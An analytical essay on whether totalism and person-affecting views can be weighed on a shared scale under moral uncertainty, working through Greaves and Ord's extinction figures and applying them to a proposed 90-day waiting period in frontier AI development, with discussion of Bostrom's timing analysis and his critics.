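# Do totalism and person-affecting ethics share a scale? The common-ground argument in decisions about the pace of AI

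## The argument for a shared scale

If companies and governments develop advanced AI more slowly, they may lower the chance that it causes human extinction, because people will have longer to learn how to make it safe. But people will go on dying during the delay, and some of them would have lived longer with the medicine that advanced AI could bring. Anyone weighing these effects needs a view on how much it matters that future generations come to exist.

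Population ethics studies choices that change who will live and how many people there will be. Philosophers disagree about whether adding happy people makes the world better. If it does, extinction is worse than almost anything else that could happen, because it removes every later life. Otherwise, extinction is bad chiefly for the people it kills, who might lose about as much by dying of cancer. Many thoughtful people can't decide between these views, but one argument offers them a way to choose anyway. According to this argument, both sides agree on the value of the welfare of people alive now, which gives them a common unit, and in that unit the future lives lost in extinction far outweigh the deaths that delaying AI would cause.

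### Which people count

Totalism is the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, write this as a product. Let |X| be the number of people in a population X, past, present and future, and let avg(X) be their average lifetime welfare. The value function is then:

V(X) = avg(X) × |X|

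On person-affecting views, by contrast, the value of an outcome depends on how people who exist anyway fare, and creating happy people does not in itself make it better. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Greaves and Ord work with two precise versions of this idea.

Presentism counts only the people who exist or have existed by the time of the choice. If P is that group, then V(X) = avg(P) × |P|.

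Necessitarianism counts only the people who will exist whichever option one chooses. If N is that group, V(X) = avg(N) × |N|.

A hypothetical case distinguishes the three. Ann is alive now. Cara will be born whatever happens, and Ben will be born only under option B.

| | Ann | Cara | Ben | Totalism | Presentism | Necessitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 50 | 40 | never exists | 90 | 50 | 90 |
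| Option B | 48 | 45 | 60 | 153 | 48 | 93 |

Presentism favours A, because only Ann's two units matter. Necessitarianism favours B by 3, because it also counts Cara. Totalism favours B by 63, nearly all of which comes from Ben's life. In a choice about the pace of AI, the two person-affecting views probably give similar answers, because a change that large would alter who meets whom and when they have children. Few people born a century from now would, like Cara, exist under either option.

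These versions of the person-affecting idea are tidy, which is partly why Greaves and Ord chose them. They set aside theories on which two outcomes can be neither equally good nor one better than the other, theories that can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and theories on which an outcome's value depends on which outcome is actual. Their analysis therefore excludes the approaches of Ralf Bader, David Heyd and Larry Temkin. Someone can like Narveson's slogan and still hold a view that the argument, as it stands, does not cover.

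### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses "choiceworthiness" to mean the strength of the reasons for an option. Each moral theory assigns its own choiceworthiness numbers, and a person has some credence in each theory, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

The simplest rule is to act on the theory one finds most likely. MacAskill and colleagues reject the rule using a case in which a person has credence 0.51 in one theory and 0.49 in another. Under the more likely theory, option A is fine and option B is slightly wrong. Under the other, A is gravely wrong and B is fine. MacAskill and colleagues attach no numbers to these labels, but illustrative numbers make the reasoning easier to follow.

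| | Theory 1 (credence 0.51) | Theory 2 (credence 0.49) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | −100 | −49 |
| Option B | −1 | 0 | −0.51 |

A person who follows the more likely theory picks A, accepting a 49% risk of a grave wrong to avoid a 51% risk of a trivial one. A person who maximises expected choiceworthiness instead multiplies the number each theory gives an option by their credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest sum, which is B by a wide margin. Greaves and Ord apply the same rule to theories of value and call the sum expected moral value.

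The simple rule's second defect is that its advice depends on how one divides theories. Suppose a person has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival. Under the rule, she follows utilitarianism. If she then learns that her utilitarianism was really two slightly different doctrines, each with credence 0.3, she must follow the rival instead, although nothing relevant to her choice has changed.

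MacAskill and colleagues also argue for the expected-value rule on the grounds that people already use it for ordinary uncertainty. They imagine Sophie, who is sure that she ought not to eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which experiences make something a person. If factual and moral doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind of doubt she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which would be bizarre. The rule also applies to facts that, unlike the results of coin tosses, could not have been otherwise, so it is no objection that moral truths are like this. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of pi should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7.

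Under the rule, a theory in which we have little credence can still decide the choice if enough is at stake on that theory. This is usually called swamping.

### The missing unit

The table above took something for granted: that −100 on one theory and −1 on the other are amounts of the same thing. Greaves and Ord show how much hangs on this with an example that pits totalism against the average view, on which an outcome's value is the average welfare of the people in it. Population A has 4 people with an average welfare of 50, so its total is 200. Population B has 16 people with an average of 25, so its total is 400. With credence one half in each theory, the naive calculation of B's advantage over A is:

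½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200) = 87.5

So B comes out ahead. If we instead write the average view's values as 50 million and 25 million, it still ranks A above B, and every ratio between its value differences stays the same. But the sum is now about minus 12.5 million, so A wins. If the average view consists only of the ranking and the ratios, the first set of numbers was no more correct than the second.

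The problem arises from how a theory's numbers are defined. Suppose that A is better than B and B is better than C. On the natural interpretation, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C when a guarantee of B is exactly as good as a coin toss between A and C. Such judgements about gambles determine all the ratios between gaps within one theory, but they leave the zero point and the size of the unit open. The open zero point is harmless because only differences between options affect the choice, but the open unit is a problem when two theories are weighed against each other.

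Several philosophers have concluded that amounts of value cannot be compared across moral theories. James Hudson and Edward Gracely rejected such comparisons altogether. Hudson gave the example of pleasure and self-realisation, which he said nobody could weigh against each other across theories. Gracely recommended acting on the theory most likely to be right. John Broome holds that such comparisons are almost always impossible. If these sceptics are right about totalism and presentism, there is no expected choiceworthiness to maximise, so the argument about AI cannot begin.

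MacAskill and colleagues reply that people make such comparisons all the time. For example, it makes sense to say that Laura used to find stealing from big corporations mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. This compares how wrong the theft is on two moral views. A sceptic can answer that theft has only moved up Laura's ranking of wrongs. But rankings alone could not explain why it seems sensible for Sophie to skip the chicken even if she thinks eating it is probably slightly better. She is responding to how bad eating it would be if she were mistaken. This seems a fair answer to anyone who says that no two theories are ever comparable, but it doesn't settle which pairs are comparable or how to convert between their scales.

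### The argument in four premises

The argument for delay supplies an exchange rate for totalism and person-affecting views.

1. Totalism and a person-affecting view give the same value to a unit of a present person's welfare. (This is the agreement premise.)
2. That agreement fixes a shared scale for the two theories.
3. On the shared scale, the loss from extinction according to totalism is vastly greater than the loss from a delay in AI according to either theory.
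4. One ought to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

Therefore even someone with a small credence in totalism should favour delay whenever it lowers the risk of extinction by more than a tiny amount.

Jacob Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argued that a person deciding which ethical theory to act on should consider both how probable each theory is and how much difference the choice makes if that theory is true. Sepielli (2009), in *What to do when you don't know what to do*, addressed how to compare the size of a difference across conflicting moral claims, and proposed relating each claim to a background ranking of actions. A common-ground comparison looks for a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on two theories, and uses that difference as the unit. According to MacAskill and colleagues, both philosophers suggested this method.

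Greaves and Ord applied the idea to totalism and presentism. They set the value of a unit of welfare in anyone's life under totalism equal to the value of a unit of welfare in a presently existing person's life under presentism. Only the size of the unit was missing, so this equation is enough to place every other value on the scale. Lengthening a living person's life by a given amount is then worth the same on both theories, while giving ten future people the same benefit is worth ten times as much on totalism and nothing on presentism. MacAskill and colleagues make the same comparison between total utilitarianism and utilitarianism restricted to people who exist now. Greaves and Ord then used the scale to weigh a small gain for living people against a small risk of extinction, though they were writing about extinction in general, not AI.

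A rival method equalises the spread of values across theories, without regard to what the theories are about. This makes swamping much harder to produce, and Greaves and Ord concede that it leaves open whether concern for future people would still prevail.

MacAskill and colleagues accept the comparison for this pair but deny that common ground is what makes comparisons true in general. They think of choiceworthiness as a quantity like mass, which each option has in some amount, so every theory's values already lie on one scale. A theory can then have an amplified version, with the same ranking and the same ratios but every difference larger. On this view, common ground is a reason to put most of one's credence in the versions of totalism and presentism that agree about present people, but it does not fix the scale, because it does not rule out the other versions.

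### How a low credence comes to decide the matter

A little algebra shows how the conclusion follows and what the shared scale contributes. Suppose a person has credence c in totalism and the rest in presentism. Measure everything in units of present people's welfare:

- D is what present people lose through the delay.
- S is what present people would lose in an extinction.
- F is the expected welfare of everyone born later, if there is no extinction.
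- p is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of extinction.

Leave aside any effect of the delay on how well later generations live. On presentism the delay is worth pS − D. Presentism is thus not indifferent to extinction, since extinction kills present people too. On totalism the delay is worth pS + pF − D. Weighted by credence, the sum is pS + cpF − D, and so delay is the better option when

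p > D / (S + cF)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk reduction, the fall in extinction probability at which the gains from delay equal the losses. For any positive credence in totalism, it approaches zero as F grows.

F is probably enormous. MacAskill and colleagues put the expected future population at tens of trillions or more, compared with the 7 billion people alive when they wrote. They calculate that even a one in ten chance that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, one to two million years, gives an expected 10 to 20 trillion further people, not counting settlement beyond Earth. That is more than a thousand future people for each person then alive. If future lives are about as good as present ones, cF would be more than a hundred times as large as S for a person with a credence of only 0.1 in totalism.

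Now drop the shared scale and multiply all of presentism's values by some number k. The break-even point becomes

p = D × (c + (1 − c)k) / (c(S + F) + (1 − c)kS)

When k is 1, as the agreement premise claims, this is the earlier formula. As k becomes very large, the break-even point approaches D / S, the answer a convinced presentist would give. As k approaches zero, it approaches D / (S + F), the answer a convinced totalist would give. So at any fixed credence strictly between 0 and 1, the scale alone can move the break-even point anywhere between those two answers.

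### Is swamping a reason to reject the rule?

Some readers will take the conclusion as proof that the rule is flawed. The philosopher Brian Hedden raised this worry about totalism and the average view. He considered a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of total welfare is equated with a unit of average welfare, one should adopt the policy under the expected-value rule unless one is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view, a result Hedden calls crazy.

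MacAskill and colleagues answer with an example from physics. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. This was no reason to decide that the planet's destruction would matter less than it seemed. A hypothesis should weigh more in a decision when more is at stake if it is true.

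Greaves and Ord are less comfortable relying on expected value. They discuss Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises any finite amount of good you name in return. You have some tiny credence that he can deliver, so handing over the wallet has the higher expected value if the promise is large enough. They think something is wrong with this reasoning, and that expected value may be a bad guide when probabilities are tiny and stakes are enormous. But it gives sound advice about insuring a house against a disaster with a probability well under 1%, and they think the extinction case is closer to insurance. This is because every theory in population ethics has ugly implications, so an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in totalism or a close relative. They still allow that it is not unreasonable to reject the expected-value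 rule because of results like theirs, but note that anyone who does needs another rule.

The insurance comparison seems right for someone with a credence of 1% or 10% in totalism who is considering a delay that would plainly lower the risk. It is less convincing if the delay's effect on the risk is also tiny and speculative, because the decision then depends on the product of two small probabilities.

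### What the agreement premise requires

There is surprisingly little published support for the agreement premise. Greaves and Ord write that the two theories seem to agree about the nature of value and to disagree about its bearers. MacAskill and colleagues call the comparison intuitively obvious. The comparison is natural, but the clear agreement between the theories is about ratios. On both, giving the same benefit to two living people is worth twice as much as giving it to one. That would still be true of presentism if every value it assigned were a million times larger. The argument also requires the theories to share a unit of the same size, which matching ratios do not establish. Sepielli's formula inferred matching sizes from matching ratios, and MacAskill and colleagues found that it gives contradictory results when one of the theories gives extra weight to the worse off.

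Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, suggests where better support might come from by contrasting two people who are unsure whether they may eat fish. The first has found two value functions, each endorsed by a philosopher he respects, and wonders which is right. He has no reason to think the functions use the same unit, so he has no justified exchange rate between them. The second, Inti, builds both hypotheses from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible, eating the fish has a value of 1 and avoiding it has a value of −1. If animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, eating the fish has a value of −6. Avoiding it still has a value of −1, because her evidence supports treating the frustration of going without it as equally bad under both hypotheses. With credence one half in each hypothesis, eating the fish has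 an expected value of −2.5 and avoiding it has an expected value of −1, so she should not eat it.

Like the agreement premise, Inti's reasoning holds the value of one thing fixed and varies whether something else counts. By Aboodi's standard, a person could justify using one unit for both answers if they started from a settled sense of how much a living person's welfare matters and then asked whether future people's welfare matters too. Someone who took totalism from one book and presentism from another would be in the same position as the man with the two functions.

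## A small gain for living people against a small risk of extinction

Whether a small credence in totalism decides a choice depends on the numbers, and Greaves and Ord supply them for a simple case. Humanity can do nothing (Safe), or it can perform an act that makes everyone now alive slightly better off but adds a small chance that no further generation will exist (Risky). They don't specify the risky act, but it could be a food additive that slightly improves everyone's health and has a tiny chance of making the whole population sterile.

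| | People alive now | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | as well off as before | exist |
| Risky, and humanity survives | slightly better off | exist |
| Risky, and humanity dies out | slightly better off | never exist |

Extinction in this model kills nobody who is alive at the time of the choice. Living people enjoy their gain and live out their lives, but no one comes after them. Presentism therefore gives no reason to avoid extinction, whereas a catastrophe that killed living people would count against Risky on both theories.

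### Why totalism's stake has no ceiling

This case uses the notation from the AI case, with S set to zero. D is now the welfare that living people forgo if they choose Safe, F is the welfare of everyone born later if humanity survives, and p is the extra chance of extinction under Risky. On presentism, Risky is better by D, however many future people there might be. On totalism, Safe is better by pF − D. If p and the average quality of future lives stay fixed, doubling the number of future people doubles pF but doesn't change D. So the ratio of pF − D to D grows without limit as the number of future people increases.

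For someone with credence c in totalism and the rest in presentism, Safe has the higher expected value when

c(pF − D) > (1 − c)D

which simplifies to c > D / (pF). Any credence above zero satisfies this if the future population is large enough. That is Greaves and Ord's "large-population limit". Once Safe pulls ahead it also stays ahead, because every further person adds to the same side.

The limit does not depend on the agreement premise. If every value on presentism were a million times larger, the right-hand side of the inequality would be too, but a big enough F would still exceed it, provided the multiplier stays the same as the population grows. The agreement premise is needed only to settle whether the future we actually expect is big enough.

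Greaves and Ord get the same result for the other theories they consider, including necessitarianism and the average view. The result can fail only for a theory on which Risky is better by an amount that grows without bound as the threatened future gets larger. They doubt that any serious theory meets this condition, with the partial exception of critical-level theories. On these theories, a new person's contribution to the value of the world is her lifetime welfare minus some critical level α, so a vast future of people just below α is very bad. Someone with 40% credence in totalism and 10% in such a theory ranks options exactly as if she had 50% credence in a theory whose critical level is α/5. Greaves and Ord suppose that the welfare of future people will exceed a 

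critical level of that kind.

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) sees a good case that most lives fall well below the most plausible positive critical level. Mogensen also notes that if inequality makes the world worse, and its badness adds up across people rather than behaving like an index such as the Gini coefficient, that badness also has no upper limit and counts in favour of extinction. The large-population limit therefore favours any theory that adds across people, and some of those theories reach the opposite conclusion from totalism about extinction.

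### The figures

Greaves and Ord's worked example goes in four steps.

1. Humanity's expected remaining lifespan is a million years, or 10,000 centuries.
2. Each century brings 7 billion new people, who live for 100 years each. That makes 70 trillion future people.
3. Choosing Safe costs each of the 7 billion people now alive 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. Together they give up the equivalent of 7 million lifetimes.
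4. Choosing Safe lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If future lives are as good as present ones, this saves an expected 700 million lifetimes.

Safe is better by 693 million lifetimes on totalism (700 million minus 7 million), while Risky is better by 7 million on the person-affecting view. The first difference is 99 times the second, so weighting the two views by credence favors Safe for anyone whose credence in totalism is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view.

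Greaves and Ord regard a million years as a very conservative estimate of how long humanity can expect to survive. Mass extinctions have happened about once every 100 million years, and the Sun will not dry out the Earth for more than a billion years. But these are natural hazards, and a million-year expectation corresponds to a constant extinction risk of only 1 in 10,000 per century. Anyone who thinks that technology has made the risk much higher, and that it will stay high, should use a smaller number, and the result is quite sensitive to that number.

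| Expected remaining lifespan | Constant risk per century | Expected lifetimes saved by Safe | Credence in totalism needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 years | 0.01% | 700 million | 1% |
| 100,000 years | 0.1% | 70 million | 10% |
| 10,000 years | 1% | 7 million | 100% |

In the bottom row, even a convinced totalist is indifferent between the two acts. But few people are sure that the risk will stay at 1% forever. Even a one in ten chance that it soon falls to the level in the top row gives an expected lifespan of about 100,000 years.

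The exchange rate matters just as much. With the million years unchanged, if a unit of welfare counts for ten times as much on presentism as on totalism, totalism needs a credence of about 9% to decide the choice. It needs just over 50% if the unit counts for a hundred times as much, and about 91% if it counts for a thousand times as much.

This sensitivity is a problem for anyone who, like MacAskill and colleagues, treats amplified versions of a theory as rivals that each deserve some credence. Suppose someone divides their credence in presentism, giving 99% of it to the version that agrees with totalism about living people and 1% to a version in which everything matters 10,000 times as much. The average multiplier is then about 101, and totalism again needs slightly more than 50%. Greaves and Ord discuss such "hysterical" theories and recommend very low credence in them, which seems right.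 But low credence avoids the problem only if it shrinks faster than the multipliers grow, and it isn't obvious why it must.

### When the spread of values sets the scale

This arithmetic uses the common-ground comparison. For structural methods, which set the exchange rate between theories by equalising the spread of their values, Greaves and Ord say that "all bets are off". They leave out the calculations, but a small version of them shows why.

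One structural method sets the variance of each theory's values over the available options to the same number. With two options, the variance depends only on the gap between them, so, as Mogensen observes, one theory can never have more at stake than another. The gap between Safe and Risky is therefore the same size on both theories, the factor of 99 disappears, and Safe wins only if totalism has more than half the credence. Mogensen concludes that the large-population result is less robust than it looks, because the exchange rate now changes with the population, which the result rules out.

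Now add a third option, Waste, which destroys 10% of every living person's lifetime welfare and does nothing else. In units of 7 million lifetimes, the values are:

| | Safe | Risky | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | 0 | 1 | −100 |
| Totalism | 0 | −99 | −100 |

The two rows have almost the same spread (standard deviations of about 47.4 and 46.9), so equalising the spreads changes almost nothing. Totalism's gap between Safe and Risky is again about a hundred times presentism's, so a credence of about 1% in totalism is enough to decide the choice. Adding an option that nobody would choose has lowered this threshold from 50% to 1%.

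Greaves and Ord consider this dependence on the list of options a formal defect of the method. The alternative is to take the variance over a much wider set, such as all possible options, but such a set is difficult to define. MacAskill and colleagues recommend equalising variance over the available options only for theories that can't be compared in any other way, and they think totalism and presentism can be. Someone who rejects the agreement premise could still fall back on the method, but with only two options they would usually need far more than 1% credence in totalism to choose Safe.

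### Hedden's policy and the atmosphere

The best-known complaint about swamping concerns a different pair of theories, totalism and the average view. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden derives the threshold for the population policy mentioned earlier. If average happiness is now x, the policy gains 24 billion × x/2 − 6 billion × x, or 6 billion x, on totalism and loses x/2 on the average view. The gain is 12 billion times the loss, so the average view outweighs totalism only if we have at least 99.9999999916% confidence in it.

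That figure depends on a questionable choice of unit. Total and average welfare are equal only in a world with one person, so the calculation in effect makes the theories agree about a one-person world. Hedden shows that they cannot then agree about larger ones. Raising one person's welfare from 4 to 10 is a gain of 6 on both theories, but doing the same for two people is a gain of 6 on the average view and 12 on totalism. If we instead make the theories agree about changes in happiness among the 6 billion people in the starting population, the average view's loss becomes 3 billion x. The policy then wins unless our credence in the average view exceeds two thirds, a result that doesn't sound crazy.

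Hedden would not be reassured, because he argues that any choice of unit only changes how large a population increase must be before totalism outweighs the average view, and that no threshold is better justified than another.

Totalism and presentism do not have this problem, because both add up wellbeing across the people they count. Raising one living person from 4 to 10 is worth 6 on both theories, and raising two is worth 12 on both. The exchange rate is the same however many people we use to set the unit, so Hedden's contradiction doesn't refute the common-ground comparison for this pair. His more basic objection still applies. He holds that nothing in the theories themselves determines how to compare them, and matching ratios don't fix the size of the unit.

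MacAskill and colleagues replied with the comparison to Teller's fear that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They also suspect that people who object to swamping are really uneasy about tiny probabilities of enormous values, which is a general problem in decision theory, unrelated to comparing moral theories.

The reply works against someone who accepts the scale and dislikes the result, but it doesn't support the scale itself. The physicists could count losses in the same unit under both hypotheses because a death is equally bad whether or not the atmosphere ignites. Whether totalism and presentism share such a unit is the question in dispute.

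The reply also assumes that we should treat moral doubt like factual doubt, which Hedden tentatively denies. He suggests that there is no important sense of "ought" in which what we ought to do depends on our uncertainty about fundamental moral facts. One of his reasons is a response to Ross, who proposed deriving exchange rates from judgements about what it would be rational to choose at various credences. Hedden says he has few such judgements to start from, except perhaps about cases where a person is all but certain of one theory. Many readers will probably have the same difficulty. Without first doing the calculation, it is hard to have an intuition about whether 3% or 30% credence in totalism should be enough to choose Safe.

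### Insurance or a mugging?

Greaves and Ord's defence is that the extinction case is closer to house insurance than to Pascal's mugging. They accept that swamping is sometimes a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. For example, someone with a tiny credence that setting cats on fire for fun is enormously good should not let that credence govern what they do.

They see two differences between the case of the cats and extinction. First, the credence in the cats case should be well under 0.0001%, whereas they suggest a credence of at least 1% in totalism and related critical-level views. Second, the advice to choose Safe is not repugnant. Most people already think that human extinction would be very bad, so the expected-value rule overrides only a mild preference for a small benefit.

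The second point seems stronger than the first. In the worked example, Safe and Risky tie at a credence of 1%, so an inquirer with the minimum credence has no margin. Her chance of preventing a loss that counts only under totalism is much lower, at 1% of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 million. Homeowners insure against much more likely events. Still, people fasten their seat belts for short drives, and giving up 0.1% of lifetime welfare is hardly comparable to handing a wallet to a stranger.

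Greaves and Ord also consider a much more lopsided case, in which we settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of the Earth's population on each planet and lives half as good as ours. This would produce 10 million times the welfare of one century on Earth. Present people would give up 10% of their quality of life for 100 years, so the stake for totalism is about 100 million times the person-affecting one, and a credence in totalism of 1 in 100 million would decide the matter. With only ten colonies lasting 1,000 years each, the ratio would still be about 49. A person with 1% credence in totalism isn't relying on a minute probability that the theory is true, so these ratios alone don't make the case a Pascal's mugging. But they do mean that the comparison with insurance depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody's credence in totalism should be much below 1%.

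Greaves and Ord concede more about a purely theoretical case. Totalism implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population, however large and happy, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living is better. By the reasoning of the large-population limit, anyone who follows the expected-value rule and has any credence in totalism, however low, must rank some such population above the happy one. (If she also has credence in critical-level theories, the lives must be slightly better than barely worth living.) Greaves and Ord admit that this is much closer to Pascal's mugging, and that it is a reason to reject the rule in its fully general form. They think the rule needs a local repair for extremely low probabilities and extremely high stakes, and that a good repair would not affect the ordinary extinction case, but they don't offer one. They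 also point out that 70 trillion is a finite number of people, so one can't dismiss totalism as ill-formed for producing infinite differences in value, as one could hope to do with the theories in earlier examples of swamping.

Infinite stakes are a worse problem for the rule than swamping. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the rule forbids him to lie. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong. The expected values are then undefined, and the rule can't rank his options. MacAskill and colleagues say that the same problem arises with purely factual uncertainty, such as whether there is an infinitely good heaven, and that it has no wholly satisfactory solution there either. This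 is a fair defence of treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, but the rule still needs repair for both.

### Proposals for limiting the effect

One way to limit swamping is to keep the shared scale but give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, as some decision theorists allow. Mogensen examines a model by Richard Pettigrew in which humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a long and very happy future and a 1 in 10 million chance of a long and miserable one. Ordinary averaging favours survival, but a totalist who is moderately risk-averse in this way would prefer extinction. Mogensen replies that we are also unsure how much happiness and suffering the rest of the universe contains, and that accounting for this can lead even very risk-averse people to favour survival. Risk aversion wouldn't limit swamping in Greaves and Ord's model, where the future is certain to be good if it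 happens. Extinction is then the worst outcome on totalism, so giving it extra weight strengthens the case for Safe.

In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025) raises a broader doubt about averaging. Davis, who heads the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applied several rules for combining ethical theories to the same set of credences and compared how each rule would divide a charitable budget. Each rule gave at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it, to one of three areas, but the rules differed on whether that was global health, animal welfare or reducing global catastrophic risks. Under one voting rule, adding one project to a list of nine changed the division substantially.

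Davis concludes that the evidence for any one rule, including maximising expected choiceworthiness, is weak, and regards the uncertainty as a reason to diversify. This is compatible with a shared scale, but it suggests that someone who is confident about the exchange rate should still hesitate to let totalism decide everything, because it is uncertain how to get from the exchange rate to a decision. However, diversifying is easier with a budget than with a choice between Safe and Risky, where one has to pick.

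Di Giovanni (2025), in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, starts from a different worry, that the distant effects of our actions may be too obscure for totalism to rank those actions at all. Suppose we know only that Risky raises or lowers the probability of extinction by at most 1 in 100,000. In Greaves and Ord's example, Safe is then somewhere between 693 million lifetimes better and 707 million worse on totalism. For a person with half her credence in each theory, Safe is on average between 343 million better and 357 million worse. The expected-value rule therefore gives no verdict, even though presentism plainly favours Risky.

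Bracketing avoids this paralysis by following the joint verdict of the largest set of moral views that together rank one option above the other. In this example that set contains only presentism, so bracketing favors Risky. But if the evidence establishes that Risky raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, the set contains both theories, and totalism outweighs presentism as before. Bracketing still averages across the views that remain, so it is compatible with the shared scale. It protects presentism only when totalism does not clearly rank the options.

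Its results can also depend on how one counts views. For example, an engineer might have to decide whether to leak a dangerous design flaw to the press or report it internally. If virtue ethics and a slightly partial consequentialism count as one view each, both options are permissible, but if each counts as two, only one option is. MacAskill and colleagues rejected the rule of following the most likely theory partly because it had the same kind of defect.

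Di Giovanni does question the scale at one point, arguing that we can't simply compare the expected values given by different views as though they were already in one unit. The huge expected values of a view that favours work on the far future may depend on precise probabilities that nobody has good grounds for, while a view that sets aside whatever we cannot estimate has smaller but better supported numbers. This is a reasonable point about views that differ over evidence. It doesn't obviously count against the agreement premise, because a totalist and a presentist can hold all the same beliefs about what Risky would do, for the same reasons, and disagree only about whose welfare counts.

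## A 90-day pause in AI development, valued by both theories

An AI system that wiped out humanity would kill everyone now living, whereas extinction in Greaves and Ord's example kills nobody now alive. So totalists and presentists may disagree less about slowing AI than about choosing between Safe and Risky.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. One provision, a waiting period, makes a good test case. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement,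 in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company has also delayed pre-training its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if developers lose control after six more generations of models, the six waits will have given humanity 84 extra days.

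The calculations below assume the proposal would delay everything that advanced AI would bring by 90 days. That probably overstates the effect of a single wait, because researchers could carry on with older models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If a wait removed all of that help, developers would still make about 45 days' worth of progress in 90 days. But the wait would recur with each major new model.

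### Bostrom's case for speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed estimate of what living people would lose from a delay. He asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if only existing people's interests count. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related and other medical conditions, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Critics often compare AI development to Russian roulette, which he thinks is misleading because the player isn't already dying.

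His simplest model is a go/no-go choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left (life expectancy at birth is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, since 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

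(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

Most of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the ceiling would be 33%. It goes back up if life also gets better. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has these ceilings:

| Remaining life expectancy after launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
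|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

None of these figures applies directly to a 90-day pause, because this model compares launching only with never launching. Another of Bostrom's models lets people choose the launch date. People die during the delay, but safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and about seven months if it starts at 5% and halves each year. If the risk never falls, an immediate launch maximises life expectancy even at a risk of 95%.

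Some of these results are fragile. If the risk is 50% and never falls, launching at once is the best choice in the model, but never launching is best if people value each later year 3% less than the one before.

Bostrom then adds the assumption that safety research goes fastest in the weeks and months after developers have a system ready to deploy, because they can then study the system itself. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to develop AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. So a person-affecting view can support a pause, especially a short one late in development. Amodei's wait is short, but it is less clear whether it would come late enough, since Amodei believes that AI cannot yet build its successors unaided.

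The paper claims less than its 97% figure suggests. It leaves out future generations and what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds with moral status. It also treats the launch date as something a person could choose, although nobody controls it. Bostrom says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Introducing the paper on an online forum, he added that anyone looking for the best timeline overall would need to consider other important factors. He had planned a companion analysis of extinction risk from an impersonal perspective, but said he might never write it.

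### Objections from Bostrom's readers

Bostrom's critics mostly complained about what he had left out. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to the person-affecting view itself. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also complained that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating that they depend on a contested moral view.

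Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* (2026) argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Häggström also describes the restriction to existing people as a kind of deniability clause, which lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour speed and, when challenged, reply that they were never recommendations.

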